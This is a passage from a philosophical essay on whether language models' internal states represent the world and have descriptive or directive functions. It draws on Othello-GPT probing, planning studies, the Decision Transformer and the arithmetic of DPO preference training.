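*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) is less favourable to the idea that Othello models have an internal board. It tests what a model has learned by giving it a small amount of new information and seeing how it extrapolates. Othello models extrapolated based on which moves were legal next rather than on the whole position. Similarly, a model predicted planets' orbits accurately, but its predictions of the forces followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's.

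Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. At any point in an Othello game, some squares affect which moves are legal next and others don't. Rofin and colleagues retrained an Othello network and measured how far each part of the training signal moved it towards its final representation of each kind of square. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for these measurements, on the paper's scale of influence.

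| Source of the training signal | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Other squares |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next move | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Predicting later moves that draw on the state | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Learning at other points in the game, through shared parameters | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

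Predicting the next move doesn't clearly require the network to represent squares that don't affect that move. The network still represents them to some extent, partly because they may matter later and partly because it uses the same parameters throughout the game, so what it learns when a square matters carries over to moves where it doesn't. Because the total influence of training on these squares is smaller, Rofin and colleagues expect the network to represent them less accurately, which would explain why its representation of the board is fragile.

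This is unusually direct evidence about selection, because it links a state to the parts of the score that produced it. All of the influence comes through predicted moves, as we would expect from proposition (1), but the state can still be about the board. Similarly, an animal's mental map can represent its territory even if the animal knows the paths to food well and the rest poorly.

The unevenness suggests that some states may have contents closer to "a disc can go here" than to a full board position. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for this, since they think a model's contents may match human concepts poorly or not at all. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the network's tendency to represent discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

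### Whether a board position is part of the world

Li and colleagues put "world" in quotation marks when they identify the board position as the world of Othello. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) is less cautious and treats the position as an external state. It compares the network to someone who listens to a game and calls out moves. The moves are nearly always legal, and the player then finds that the listener has arranged two kinds of seeds to match the board exactly.

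The listener's seeds correspond to discs on a real board, but there was no such board for the 20 million random games used to train Othello-GPT. A program generated the games, and each position was only what the rules implied given the moves so far. Because the moves and rules determine the position exactly, any error the network makes about the position is also an error about the list of moves. Nothing in its training could separate the content "this square is black" from "these moves, under the rules, make this square black".

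Even so, the position is more than a fact about which tokens tend to follow which, since no token records it and the network has to compute it from the whole game. The experiments are good evidence that a next-token predictor can acquire states for hidden variables in the process that produced its data. But because the data fully determine the hidden variable in this case, the experiments give little reason to think the predictor acquires states about anything outside the data.

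The championship games could provide a better test because people played them. If the person recording a game wrote down the wrong square for one move, the players' later moves would still follow from the real position, so some would look odd or even illegal to anyone relying on the written list. A model that used these moves to infer where the disc really was would predict the rest of the game better than one that only applied the rules to the list. Researchers could add such errors to the training games and check whether the model's internal board matches the real position or the recorded one.

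If the later moves in a transcript followed the real position, a mistake about that position would raise the loss, even if the model's internal board matched the written moves perfectly. That would be a reason to say that training had selected the board for tracking the game rather than the transcript. In the Poland case, by contrast, the fact changes but the text stays the same, so the change can't affect the loss. Pretraining can favour a state for tracking a fact only to the extent that differences in the fact affect the text.

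### Models trained on ordinary text

Much of the evidence about ordinary language models concerns structural correspondence. A set of internal states corresponds structurally to a set of things in the world if one can pair them up so that the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. The relations can be of different kinds. For example, distances between vectors might mirror similarities between colours.

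In one of several examples Williams discusses, Abdou and colleagues compared the activity that colour words produce in three language models with a standard map of how people perceive colours, and found a modest but statistically significant match. In another, Gurnee and Tegmark studied two other models, Llama 2 and Pythia, and found directions in their activity that follow the order of historical events and the location of places.

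Almost any two structures correspond under some way of pairing their parts. The activity of a frog's neurons might happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the asteroids have nothing to do with how the frog catches flies. Williams therefore holds that a structural correspondence grounds representation only if the system exploits it, which involves two conditions.

The system's processing must be sensitive to the relations among its internal states. If differences in the colour of someone's neurons happened to mirror something in their surroundings, this would not affect their thinking, because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. The system's success at its tasks must also depend on how closely its internal structure matches the external one.

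There is some evidence that language models meet the condition on sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that some models, when asked for a country's capital, add a particular vector to their activity at certain layers. They took the vector that leads from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it while a model was processing other countries. For China, the result was "Beijing". The method was unreliable, and it had no effect in 37% of cases.

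The condition on success is harder to meet because a text-only model's tasks all consist of producing text. Williams, like Shea, defines success by the outcomes that stabilised the system's behaviour, and in pretraining these were probable continuations of text. The match with colours might then be only a by-product. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that reflect how the colours look, so vectors that mirror the use of the words will also mirror the colours to some extent. Those who hold that pretrained states represent co-occurrence statistics think this fully explains the match.

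Williams leaves both possibilities open, since a model might use a record of the actual capitals as a step towards predicting what people will write. To decide between them, Williams proposes altering a model's internal structure to bring it closer either to the real relations between countries and capitals or to the statistics of the words. If the model uses the real relations, moving its structure closer to them should improve its performance more than moving it closer to the word statistics. The test works only if the two structures differ, as they would if "Australia" occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". For a base model, better performance has to mean giving more probability to likely text, even where that text is false.

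Chen and colleagues ran an experiment of roughly this kind on two pretrained models. They moved the models' activity for a city's name towards or away from the values a probe associated with the city's true latitude and longitude. Moving it away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving it closer helped slightly. As Williams points out, they scored the answers against the geographical facts, which is the wrong standard for these models. They also didn't test the rival structure of word statistics, which could still explain the result.

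More recently, Rofin and colleagues studied how states arise in pretrained models. They applied their method to a large language model and found that the features with unusually high or low influence on later tokens tended to concern formal domains such as code. This only loosely supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's emphasis on domains with fixed rules, because a feature may help predict later lines of a program without being about anything beyond the program.

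Even a clear result in Williams's test would need interpretation, because co-occurrence is only one of many textual structures. Some fact about the text, however complicated, will always predict the text at least as well as any fact about the world. The extreme case is a list of the probability of every continuation in every context, but no model has room for such a list, and it wouldn't explain how a model with limited parameters predicts so well. Suppose that moving a state closer to the facts about capitals improved predictions across news, fiction and timetables, and that no equally simple textual structure did as well. The facts about capitals would then better explain why training kept the state.

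Proposition (1) is therefore right about a base model's overall task, but it doesn't follow that the model's internal states are only about text. The Othello experiments make it plausible that prediction can select for states about the world where the world systematically affects the text. Nobody has yet shown that it does so for colours, cities and capitals, because the experiments on these have not ruled out word statistics as the better explanation.

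## Whether a text predictor can have directive functions

Even if pretraining produces states about the world, those states might only describe it. Proposition (2), that pretraining gives at most descriptive functions, therefore needs its own argument. The following example tests it.

Suppose a book of annotated chess games includes one where White comments, "I want my knight on f5." The knight is on d2 and can reach f5 in three moves, through either f1 and g3 or f3 and d4. In the book, White's next move is knight to f1. During pretraining on this book, a base model assigns probabilities to each token. Later, someone might give it the game up to White's comment and have it write the rest.

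### The fixed-target argument

During pretraining, the book already has the knight going to f1. If the model puts most of its probability on a pawn move, its loss goes up, but the book stays the same. The model's next input is still the knight move and then Black's reply, a practice called teacher forcing. This suggests an argument for (2):

1. Pretraining gives a state a directive function only if it keeps the state because of something the state brought about.
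2. The correct next token is already in the document, so the model's prediction can't change it.
3. The next input also comes from the document, so the prediction can't change anything the model has to predict later.
4. Pretraining therefore never keeps a state because of what it brought about in the text or the world.

The informal forum posts that treat a base model's states as belief-like also compare the model to a mirror that reflects whatever text it receives and has no strong convictions or desires of its own. The comparison fits pretraining well, but it fits less well once the model writes more than one token, because the text it reflects then includes its own output.

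In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that people often conflate teacher-forced training with autoregressive inference, in which a model continues from its own earlier tokens. The fixed-target argument concerns only training, but much of the case against it comes from what happens afterwards.

### Planning ahead when the model writes

When the model writes the rest of the chess game, each move it writes becomes part of its next input. A state that represents the knight on f5 could lead it to write knight to f1, then to g3, then to f5. That looks like a plan, which is a directive state.

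Researchers have mostly looked for such states in rhyming couplets, where the last word of a line constrains the words before it. In an early case, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the model began the line. When researchers suppressed it, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

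In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require a plan to involve both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, a state causes the model to write a particular word later. In backward planning, the same state also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word. In the chess game, forward planning would eventually put the knight on f5, and backward planning would produce the moves that take it there.

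Hanna and Ameisen found both in a very simple case. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 usually did so, while the two smallest versions always wrote "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the article, and setting them to zero made "an" less likely. The results for couplets were weaker. When the researchers changed the rhyme features, the larger models switched to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it did not make the new rhyme any easier to predict.

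Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, report much more widespread planning, in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They altered each model's activity at the end of a couplet's first line by adding the average difference in activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another. One model's second line then ended "bathed in a golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing". They also removed the first line and the second line's final word, then had the model supply that word again. The model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the line's earlier words led up to it.

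These results depend partly on what counts as a plan. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from larger models' activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme to match, in up to 63% of attempts. The other models kept relying on the last word of the first line, so their rhymes may have come from the prompt rather than a stored plan.

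Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that a small model, Gemma-2-2B, completed the carrot couplet without planning but did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it wrote a program to compute tetrahedral numbers using the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. A feature for the "2" in the last factor was active before the model began writing the formula. Suppressing that feature made the model write a different program, which failed its tests.

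Fine-tuning can't fully explain why language models plan, because base models plan too. Nainani and colleagues found planning in the base version of Gemma-2-2B, though it carried out its plans less well than the instruction-tuned version. Maar and colleagues also found planning in base models, and more of it after instruction tuning. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, base models were slightly better than tuned models at choosing between "a" and "an", but worse at choosing between "is" and "are" before a number.

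The plans are usually short. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models planned only a few tokens ahead when generating strings from a formal grammar, but further ahead when finding a path. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), two models generated random samples. Their activity predicted later tokens much less well the further ahead those tokens were, but the predictions improved as more of the models' own output built up in the context. A model's early choices thus seem to set a pattern that its later choices follow.

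Some base models have states that represent a later word and influence the words before it. Proposition (2) depends on whether pretraining kept these states because they steered the text or because they predicted it.

The training signal favours forecasting. Rofin and colleagues' analysis implies that the loss at a later position can affect how the model computes an earlier state only through attention, which lets later positions draw on earlier ones, or through parameters that all positions share. Neither route passes through a token the model has written. Pretraining can therefore keep a state for "knight on f5" because it helps predict the moves in the book, but not because it caused any of them.

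Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, investigated how far pretraining makes models prepare for later predictions. In what they call pre-caching, a model computes something that doesn't help with the next token but will help later. Under their breadcrumbs hypothesis, whatever helps with the next token also happens to help later. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, in which later losses could not shape earlier states. In one setting of an artificial task that required preparation, the ordinary model's error was 0.016 and the myopic model's was 0.97. The difference was small for language models the size of GPT-2 but larger for one with 2.8 billion parameters.

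Rofin and colleagues used the same method on very small models trained on children's stories. The myopic models did clearly worse than ordinary ones, with a loss of 3.29 compared with 2.53. In the larger model Gemma 2, however, the features most useful for predicting several tokens ahead tended not to be pre-cached. Even when pre-caching does occur, it stores information for a later prediction, and training does not reward the model for changing what comes next in the text.

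Shea's test for descriptive content gives the same result. A state that forecasts "accountant" helps the model predict "an", and it would help just as much if it only detected that the writer was about to write "accountant". During pretraining the state helped only in this way, because "accountant" was already in the document. When the model generates text, the state also causes "accountant" to appear, but that effect had no influence on whether training kept the state.

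If pretraining selected for steering, we would expect it to teach planning better than it does. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a simple route-finding task in which two kinds of network failed to learn the crucial first step. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that training shows the model the correct early steps, so it can learn to fill in the later ones without working out the route. The difficult first choice then gets too little training signal. Similarly, a model that has already seen the knight go to f1 and g3 can predict f5 without having foreseen it two moves earlier. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may create more pressure to plan, because bad planning then has consequences for the model.

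### Copying an agent's choices

Unlike a table of rainfall, a chess book records decisions. If a model could predict a strong player's move in every position, anyone who played its predictions would play like that player. Imitation learning works this way. An early example is ALVINN, a neural network that learned to drive a van from human driving. It seems natural to call its steering output directive, and a predicted knight move may seem directive too.

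The Decision Transformer makes the comparison closer still. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, recast reinforcement learning as sequence prediction. Their model trains on records of past behaviour, and each step in a record lists the situation, the action taken and the return-to-go

R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

which is the total reward from step t to the end. The model learns to predict the action from the rest. To use it, someone enters a high return and carries out the actions it predicts. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), people generally enter a return above the highest that is theoretically possible.

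An ordinary base model can do something similar with chess, because files of chess games often give the result before the moves. Someone who wants good moves for White can write at the top that White won and have the model continue the file. The model's state for "White won" then leads it to write moves typical of games that White won, much as a goal would.

But pretraining kept this state because White had won the games with that heading. It served as a report, and the user has turned it into a target. A correct prediction can then be a bad choice of move. Suppose two moves are equally common in some position. One sets a trap that wins 20% of games and loses the rest, while the other is a sound move that wins 15% and draws the rest. With one point for a win and half a point for a draw, the trap earns 0.2 points on average and the sound move 0.575. Yet 20 of every 35 wins come from the trap,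 so a model that has read "White won" should give the trap a probability of 57%.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows that methods like the Decision Transformer have this problem wherever chance affects the outcome, even with unlimited data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that these methods find the best policy only in nearly deterministic environments or when the user enters a suitable return.

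An online version of the Decision Transformer acts in its environment and then learns from the results. Its training replaces the target return with the return the model achieved, then continues to predict actions from the corrected record. Anscombe's detective likewise corrects his list to match what the shopper bought. In *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*, Luo and Zhu (2026) removed the replacement step and trained on reward. They explain, following earlier work, that supervised training learns how actions vary with the target return, whereas improvement depends on how the return responds to actions.

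Luo and Zhu tested both approaches on three simulated walking and hopping tasks, starting from models trained on random behaviour. Continued prediction scored an average of 20, compared with about 107 for each of their two reward methods. But the reward methods used far more interaction with the environment, and one did worse than prediction in mazes. The results support the distinction between copying actions and learning from their effects, but they don't show that training on reward always works better.

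Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe another way in which predicting an expert differs from acting as one. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the right one, so a model trained on the expert's behaviour learns that the opened box contains the prize:

P(prize | box opened) = 1

Now the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, because in its training data the choice of box was evidence of what the expert knew. The correct probability is

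P(prize | do(box opened)) = ½

where "do" marks an action as the model's own intervention, which carries no such evidence.

The same thing could happen in the chess game. Strong players seldom give up a queen unless they have calculated that it wins, so a queen sacrifice in a book is good evidence that White will win. If the model writes a sacrifice itself, its later predictions will shift towards a White win even though nobody has calculated whether the sacrifice works. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem disappears when the input reveals everything the expert knew. Where it does arise, it is the kind of error one would expect from states that training kept because they helped forecast someone else's choices.

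As some might point out, selection did take place before training, because authors choose good games for their books. But they selected the moves on the page, not the model's internal states. The model lowers its loss by predicting White's next move in the book even when that move throws away the queen.

ALVINN's steering output is a harder case. It is reasonable to call it directive, because engineers connected it to a wheel so that it would drive the van, much as a manufacturer gives a thermostat its function. But that function comes from how the engineers used the network, not from how closely its outputs matched human driving. Imitation and reward training can use formally similar updates, so it may not be possible to tell from the mathematics alone which effects a state was selected for.

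### Representing a player's goal

To predict White's moves well, a model may need a state that represents White's desire to have the knight on f5. A critic of (2) can argue that this state is effectively a goal, since it combines with information about the board to produce suitable moves.

But a model can represent someone's goal without having it. Anscombe's detective could predict the shopper's route by working out what is on the shopping list, without wanting any butter. The difference is clearest when the person fails. Suppose Black could capture a knight on g3, and White's comments show that White often misses such threats. The best prediction may then be that White moves the knight there and loses it. The state that represents White's goal has helped the model predict a game in which White never achieves that goal, and the state is still correct. It would be wrong if White had wanted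 the knight somewhere else, so it fails the way a description does.

When the model writes the game itself, there is no player for the state to be right or wrong about. The state still leads the model to write moves that take the knight towards f5, so the description makes itself true. Ordinary beliefs can also make themselves true, as when someone gives a better presentation because they expected it to go well.

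A better version of the objection appeals to Shea's example of the rat whose place cells first describe its location and then serve as targets. A state can acquire a directive role when something starts to use it differently, and a base model that writes White's moves does seem to use White's goal as a target. But this new use is a selected function only if learning or evolution stabilised it. Pretraining did not, because the model never received credit for getting a knight to f5. If directive content comes from reward, as Butlin's work suggests, the absence of reward is another reason the state lacks such content.

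The objection is stronger for anyone who cares about what a state does now rather than why it exists. In Demski's terms, the state might be structurally optimised for getting the knight to f5 without being historically optimised for it. That could matter a great deal to someone predicting the model's behaviour, but proposition (2) is about the functions that pretraining gives a state.

### Forecasting a token and writing it

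The last objection is that the state just before the output may mean both "the next move is knight to f1" and "write knight to f1". This state gives knight to f1 a high probability. When the model is writing, the state both forecasts the move and causes it to appear, much as the hen's call both describes food and brings the chicks to it.

The fixed-target argument challenges the second half of this content, because the model never writes a move during pretraining. Its probabilities are only compared with the move in the book. But the state does bring about a high probability for knight to f1, and training keeps the state because that probability lowers the loss. The argument's conclusion covers only the text and the world, so it doesn't rule out a function of producing this probability. If a directive function is simply a function of bringing something about, this state has one, which is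 to bring about the model's own prediction.

On the weaker reading of "directive", proposition (2) is false, but for a reason that applies to almost any working part of any network. The stronger reading adds Ward's requirement that a state be able to reach its outcome through different behaviours. The final state seems to fail this requirement because a fixed calculation turns it into probabilities, which makes it a trigger, like the firing of a motoneuron.

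States further from the output can do better on Ward's test. In Maar and colleagues' experiments, altering the model's state towards one rhyme could lead to many different lines and final words. If the model's state for "knight on f5" works similarly, the model might write the route through f3 and d4 instead of the one through g3 when Black has made g3 unsafe. These behaviours differ even by a coarse standard, since the knight moves to different squares.

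But pretraining kept such a state because it helped predict where White's knight would go. Training kept the final state for producing an effect, which is the right kind of history, but that state lacks flexibility. The planning state may be flexible, but training did not keep it for producing an effect. A state between the two might raise the probability of a move by several internal routes, though whether these count as different behaviours depends on how finely one divides them. Even if they do, the state would direct only the model's prediction. Training could select a flexible state for getting the knight to f5 only if the score depended on moves that the model had written itself.

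## Whether fine-tuning for accuracy ties states to the world

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting "Sydney" wherever a document wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. In fine-tuning, developers can reward the true answer even when a false one is more common in writing. This difference is the main reason to accept proposition (3), that fine-tuning gives world-involving functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière develop it into what they call the argument from post-training, where "post-training" means the stages after pretraining.

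### The argument from post-training

To keep the argument simple, they consider preference training in which factual accuracy alone decides which of two answers counts as better. In outline, the argument is:

1. Preference training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely.
2. In this example the preferred answer is always the accurate one, and accuracy depends on how things are outside language.
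3. Some of the model's internal states carry information about the relevant facts, and this information helps the model give accurate answers.
4. Training therefore keeps these states, or gives them more influence, because they carry this information.
5. If training keeps a state because it carries information about something, carrying that information is one of the state's functions.
6. These states therefore have a world-involving function and meet both conditions for referring to the world.

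The conclusion can hold even for a model that sometimes makes things up, because its states can still have the function of tracking facts, just as a damaged heart still has the function of pumping. But the conclusion covers only the domains in which training emphasised accuracy.

Their example uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). In place of the reward model's score, r(y), DPO uses β log[π(y)/π₀(y)], which depends on how much more likely the model is to give the answer now than when preference training began. The loss for one pair is

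L = −log σ( β log[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)] )

where y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. The model lowers this loss by making y₊ more likely relative to y₋ than it was at the start. As in RLHF, β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point.

Suppose we ask a pretrained model for the capital of Australia. Writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, so the model might give "Sydney" a probability of 0.60 and "Canberra" 0.30. The table shows the loss at this starting point and after two possible changes, with β set to 1 to simplify the arithmetic.

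| Probability of "Canberra" | Probability of "Sydney" | Loss if raters prefer "Canberra" | Loss if raters prefer "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (start) | 0.60 (start) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 0.22 |

In the middle row, "Canberra" has become twice as likely and "Sydney" half as likely. The difference between the two logarithms is log 4, or about 1.39. Since σ(1.39) is 0.8, the loss when raters prefer "Canberra" is −log 0.8, or 0.22. Developers often set β nearer 0.1, and the same change would then lower the loss only to 0.63, so training would push the two probabilities further apart.

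In this calculation, only the choice of which answer to label "preferred" depends on facts about Australia. If raters apply the label accurately, the fact that Canberra is the capital affects the model through the label. Williams makes a similar point that RLHF tends to select against false answers because they are false.

One pair would give little support to step 4. Training could lower the loss by making "Canberra" more likely after this question, without using any state that tracks capitals. With many pairs on many subjects, memorising each answer becomes less efficient, and it doesn't help with new questions. A state that carries information about Australia's capital can also help with questions about the country's parliament or foreign embassies. The base model may already have such a state from pretraining, and preference training could then give that state more influence over the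 answer.

### A function that concerns the world but only describes it

If the argument succeeds, some state in the model has the function of tracking which city is Australia's capital. That function is world-involving, because success depends on facts about Australia. It is also descriptive, because the state has no part in making Canberra the capital and so, by Shea's test, contributes to success only by detecting a fact. If the Australian government moved to Sydney, the state would be false and would need to be changed.

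The argument therefore supports proposition (3) but not (4), the claim that training on reward gives directive functions. *Are language models rational?* (2024) uses similar reasoning to explain how a model could acquire beliefs. A pretrained model's states might represent things, but truth is not part of their standard of correctness, so they might not be beliefs. When human feedback rewards truthfulness, training can select states because they help the model be truthful, and those states can become beliefs. This is almost the reverse of the informal contrast from the AI forums, in which a base model has belief-like states and later training adds desire-like ones.

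Training for accuracy may also strengthen a tendency to write the true answer when a false one is more common. That tendency could be directive, since it concerns what to write. But steps 3 to 6 are about the states that carry information about the facts, so they give no reason to call it directive.

Coelho Mollo and Millière add that helpfulness and harmlessness, the other usual aims of preference training, are also world-involving. Helpfulness depends on whether the answer assists users with their goals. For example, if someone asks how to stop a tap dripping, a helpful answer leads to the tap no longer dripping. This looks more promising for (4), because here success is something the answer brings about.

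In ordinary preference training, however, the rater compares two answers about fixing a dripping tap before anyone has tried the repair, so the result of the repair can't affect the update. Training may keep a state because it carries the information that worn washers cause drips, but that function is descriptive too. If developers instead collected ratings after users had tried the repair, training could keep a state because it led to advice that stopped taps dripping, which would be a reason to call its function directive.

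Harmlessness raises the same issue. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that avoiding harm requires sensitivity to what an output might cause. A model that refuses to explain how to make a toxic gas from household chemicals may have a state that describes what the chemicals do when mixed. But that state has the function of preventing poisonings only if the poisonings it prevented help explain why training kept it, and raters who see only text don't find out about any prevented poisonings.

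They also think instruction tuning alone might give models world-involving functions, because following many instructions successfully requires keeping track of things outside language. But they treat factual accuracy as the clearest case, and their argument doesn't depend on the other cases.

### Whether fine-tuning is different enough to matter

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) disputes the contrast between pretraining and fine-tuning. It describes fine-tuning as largely the same process as pretraining, but on more specialised data and with people sometimes deciding which completion is correct. If models learn to predict tokens throughout training, any implicit beliefs they have are about statistical correlations between tokens.

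This is a fair description of instruction tuning, which uses the pretraining loss. It doesn't fit the DPO example, where training favours "Canberra" even though "Sydney" is the more probable continuation. And if people decide which completion is correct by checking whether it is true, the truth has affected the training, whatever the mathematical operation is called.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Jumbly Grindrod raises a different objection, finding it odd that fine-tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", could decide whether a model's states are about anything. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3 improved on the best previous results in a range of language tasks, including results from fine-tuned models. This kind of performance led people to ask whether language models mean anything, so Grindrod thinks it would be strange if the answer depended on something else.

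Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how capable a system is and whether its internal states are meaningful are separate questions. Many simple organisms have meaningful internal states but do nothing impressive, while a complex system might produce impressive outputs without having any such states. A stage of training could therefore add little to a model's abilities and still introduce a standard by which its states are right or wrong.

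On a theory of selected functions, this reply is correct, because a state's function depends on why the state is there, not on how much training it took. One of Grindrod's own examples helps show how training for accuracy differs from training for prediction. Grindrod imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. The model would probably learn to predict this language well, but its developers could not then train it for accuracy, because no sentence in the language would be true or false.

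The claim that fine-tuning is marginal has also become less convincing since GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Coelho Mollo and Millière wrote in 2026 that fine-tuning had become increasingly central to what models can do. Part of Grindrod's worry remains, because the state for Canberra might come almost entirely from pretraining, with preference training only increasing its influence. Whether increasing a state's influence counts as selecting it depends on what selection requires.

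Grindrod's own solution is to apply theories of linguistic meaning to language models instead of theories of mental content. A speaker can use the name "Aristotle" because other people already have a practice of using it, and a language model might similarly produce meaningful words by depending on an existing language. But that would leave open what the model's internal states are about.

### When the raters are wrong

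*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, holds that fine-tuned states represent the beliefs people express in texts and in the labels they give to outputs. It also argues that a model can understand things about the world without having states directed at the world. On this view, a tuned model could be very good at geography even though proposition (3) is false.

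The argument from post-training assumes that the preferred answer is always the accurate one, but real raters usually have to go by what they believe, which can be wrong. Suppose they think Sydney is the capital of Australia and mark it as the better answer. The loss, shown in the last column of the table, then rises from 0.69 to 1.61 if the model moves towards "Canberra" and falls to 0.22 if it moves towards "Sydney". Training therefore moves the model towards the raters' opinion even when that opinion conflicts with the fact.

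The comparison with animals makes it harder for Coelho Mollo and Millière to argue that fine-tuning for accuracy ties a model's states to the world. A frog that snaps at a pellet that looks like a fly gets nothing to eat, so natural selection favoured frogs for catching flies, not for catching things that look like flies. But if raters wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that answers "Sydney" gets the same reward as one that gives a true answer to well-informed raters.

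The raters' beliefs explain the pattern of rewards as simply as the facts do, and they also cover the cases where the raters are wrong. This weakens a possible defense, that the facts best explain the whole pattern because accurate answers about capitals, boiling points and wars have little in common except accuracy. A similar argument had some force for pretraining, where the alternative explanation was a long list of textual contexts.

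A state can track something other than what training rewards. Evolution selects for leaving descendants, but edge-detecting cells track edges. Similarly, preference training might reward approval and still preserve states that track facts, if tracking facts is the best available way to get approval.

Whether tracking the world is the best way to match the raters' judgments depends on what kind of mistakes they make. Suppose they judge 1,000 pairs of answers about capitals and get 980 right. If the 20 mistakes follow no pattern, no state can predict the mistakes on new questions, so a state that tracks the real capitals does as well as any other. Now suppose the raters always take a country's largest city to be its capital, so for Nigeria they prefer Lagos to Abuja. A state that tracks the raters' beliefs will then do better than one that tracks capitals. So will a state that tracks which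 city is largest, which is also a fact about the world.

Under this theory, whether the model makes a mistake when it says "Sydney" after training with mistaken raters depends on which state produced the answer and what else that state does. The answer may come from a general state for capitals, which training kept because it helped the model give the right answer in the many pairs that the raters judged correctly. That history gives the state the function of tracking capitals, so "Sydney" is an error even though the raters rewarded it. But if training produced a separate state for this one question, the only relevant history is that raters approved of "Sydney", and nothing in that history makes the answer wrong.

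Researchers could get some evidence by recruiting raters who share a known misconception, having them label the training pairs, and leaving out some of the cases to which the misconception applies. If the trained model gave true answers in the omitted cases, that would suggest training had favoured states that track the facts. False answers would be harder to interpret, as the example of the largest city shows.

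Williams's proposal to adjust a model's internal structure towards either the real capitals or the word statistics could also help. For a model tuned for accuracy, Williams would measure whether the change leads to more true answers, rather than more probable text. Williams also thinks there is more reason to expect states that correspond to the real world in such a model than in a base model. But scoring answers by truth assumes that training made truth the model's task, which *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* denies. Researchers would also need to score the same answers by the raters' approval, and include questions the raters get wrong.

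### Whether the connection to the world is borrowed

Cojocariu would reject proposition (3) even if raters never made mistakes. When a frog misses a fly, the same animal whose states track the fly goes hungry. In preference training, the model undergoes selection, but the raters are the ones in contact with the world. A rater compares an answer with her own beliefs, and the model is then trained on a number that makes similar text more or less likely. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world derives from the raters'.

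Cojocariu illustrates the lack of contact by imagining settlers who take an Earth-trained language model to Mars. The settlers soon use the word "outside" differently, because going outside unprotected would kill them. The model keeps recommending stepping outside for fresh air until the settlers' writing becomes part of its training data.

This example shows that the model's information is out of date, but not that its states are only about text. Someone who had not heard that Poland had moved its capital would still have a belief about Poland, though a false one. The settlers could also correct the model by rating its answers. They would reject its advice about fresh air because there is almost no air outside, so the conditions on Mars would help explain the change in the model.

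It also doesn't seem to matter in general that the reward comes through someone else's judgement. A handler who trains a dog to find explosives decides when it has earned a treat, but the dog's alert is still about explosives. The comparison is imperfect, because the dog can smell the explosives itself. Cojocariu emphasises this kind of direct connection, noting that the cell in the frog's eye stops firing when the fly is gone, whereas nothing that happens in Canberra changes a trained model's state. But people can refer to Aristotle, whom they know about only through texts and testimony, so reference doesn't always require present contact.

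Cojocariu can reply that people understand testimony because they have already experienced the world. A child meets dogs before learning the word "dog", and on Cojocariu's view no amount of training on text can replace those encounters. Cojocariu accepts that training involves genuine selection, but holds that selection explains meaning only in organisms already in contact with the world. Anyone who agrees should reject (3). They should also doubt (4), because if selection gives a language model's states no content, reward cannot give them directive content.

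### Rewards that a machine checks

Task rewards score answers without a human rater, but they can still depend on a person's opinion. Suppose a program compares the model's answers with a list of capitals, and whoever wrote the list put "Sydney" for Australia. The program will reward "Sydney", just as the mistaken raters did. For facts like this one, an answer key has the same problem as a rater, because it records what someone believed.

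With computer code, the check can depend less on opinion. If a program crashes when the tests run, the model gets no reward, even if a developer believes the program works. Even badly chosen tests give results that depend on what the program does. Similarly, a proof checker can reject a proof that every rater would have accepted. But these checks work best in formal domains, where it is least clear that success depends on anything outside language. A running program is more clearly part of the world than the validity of a proof is, because it is an event in a computer.

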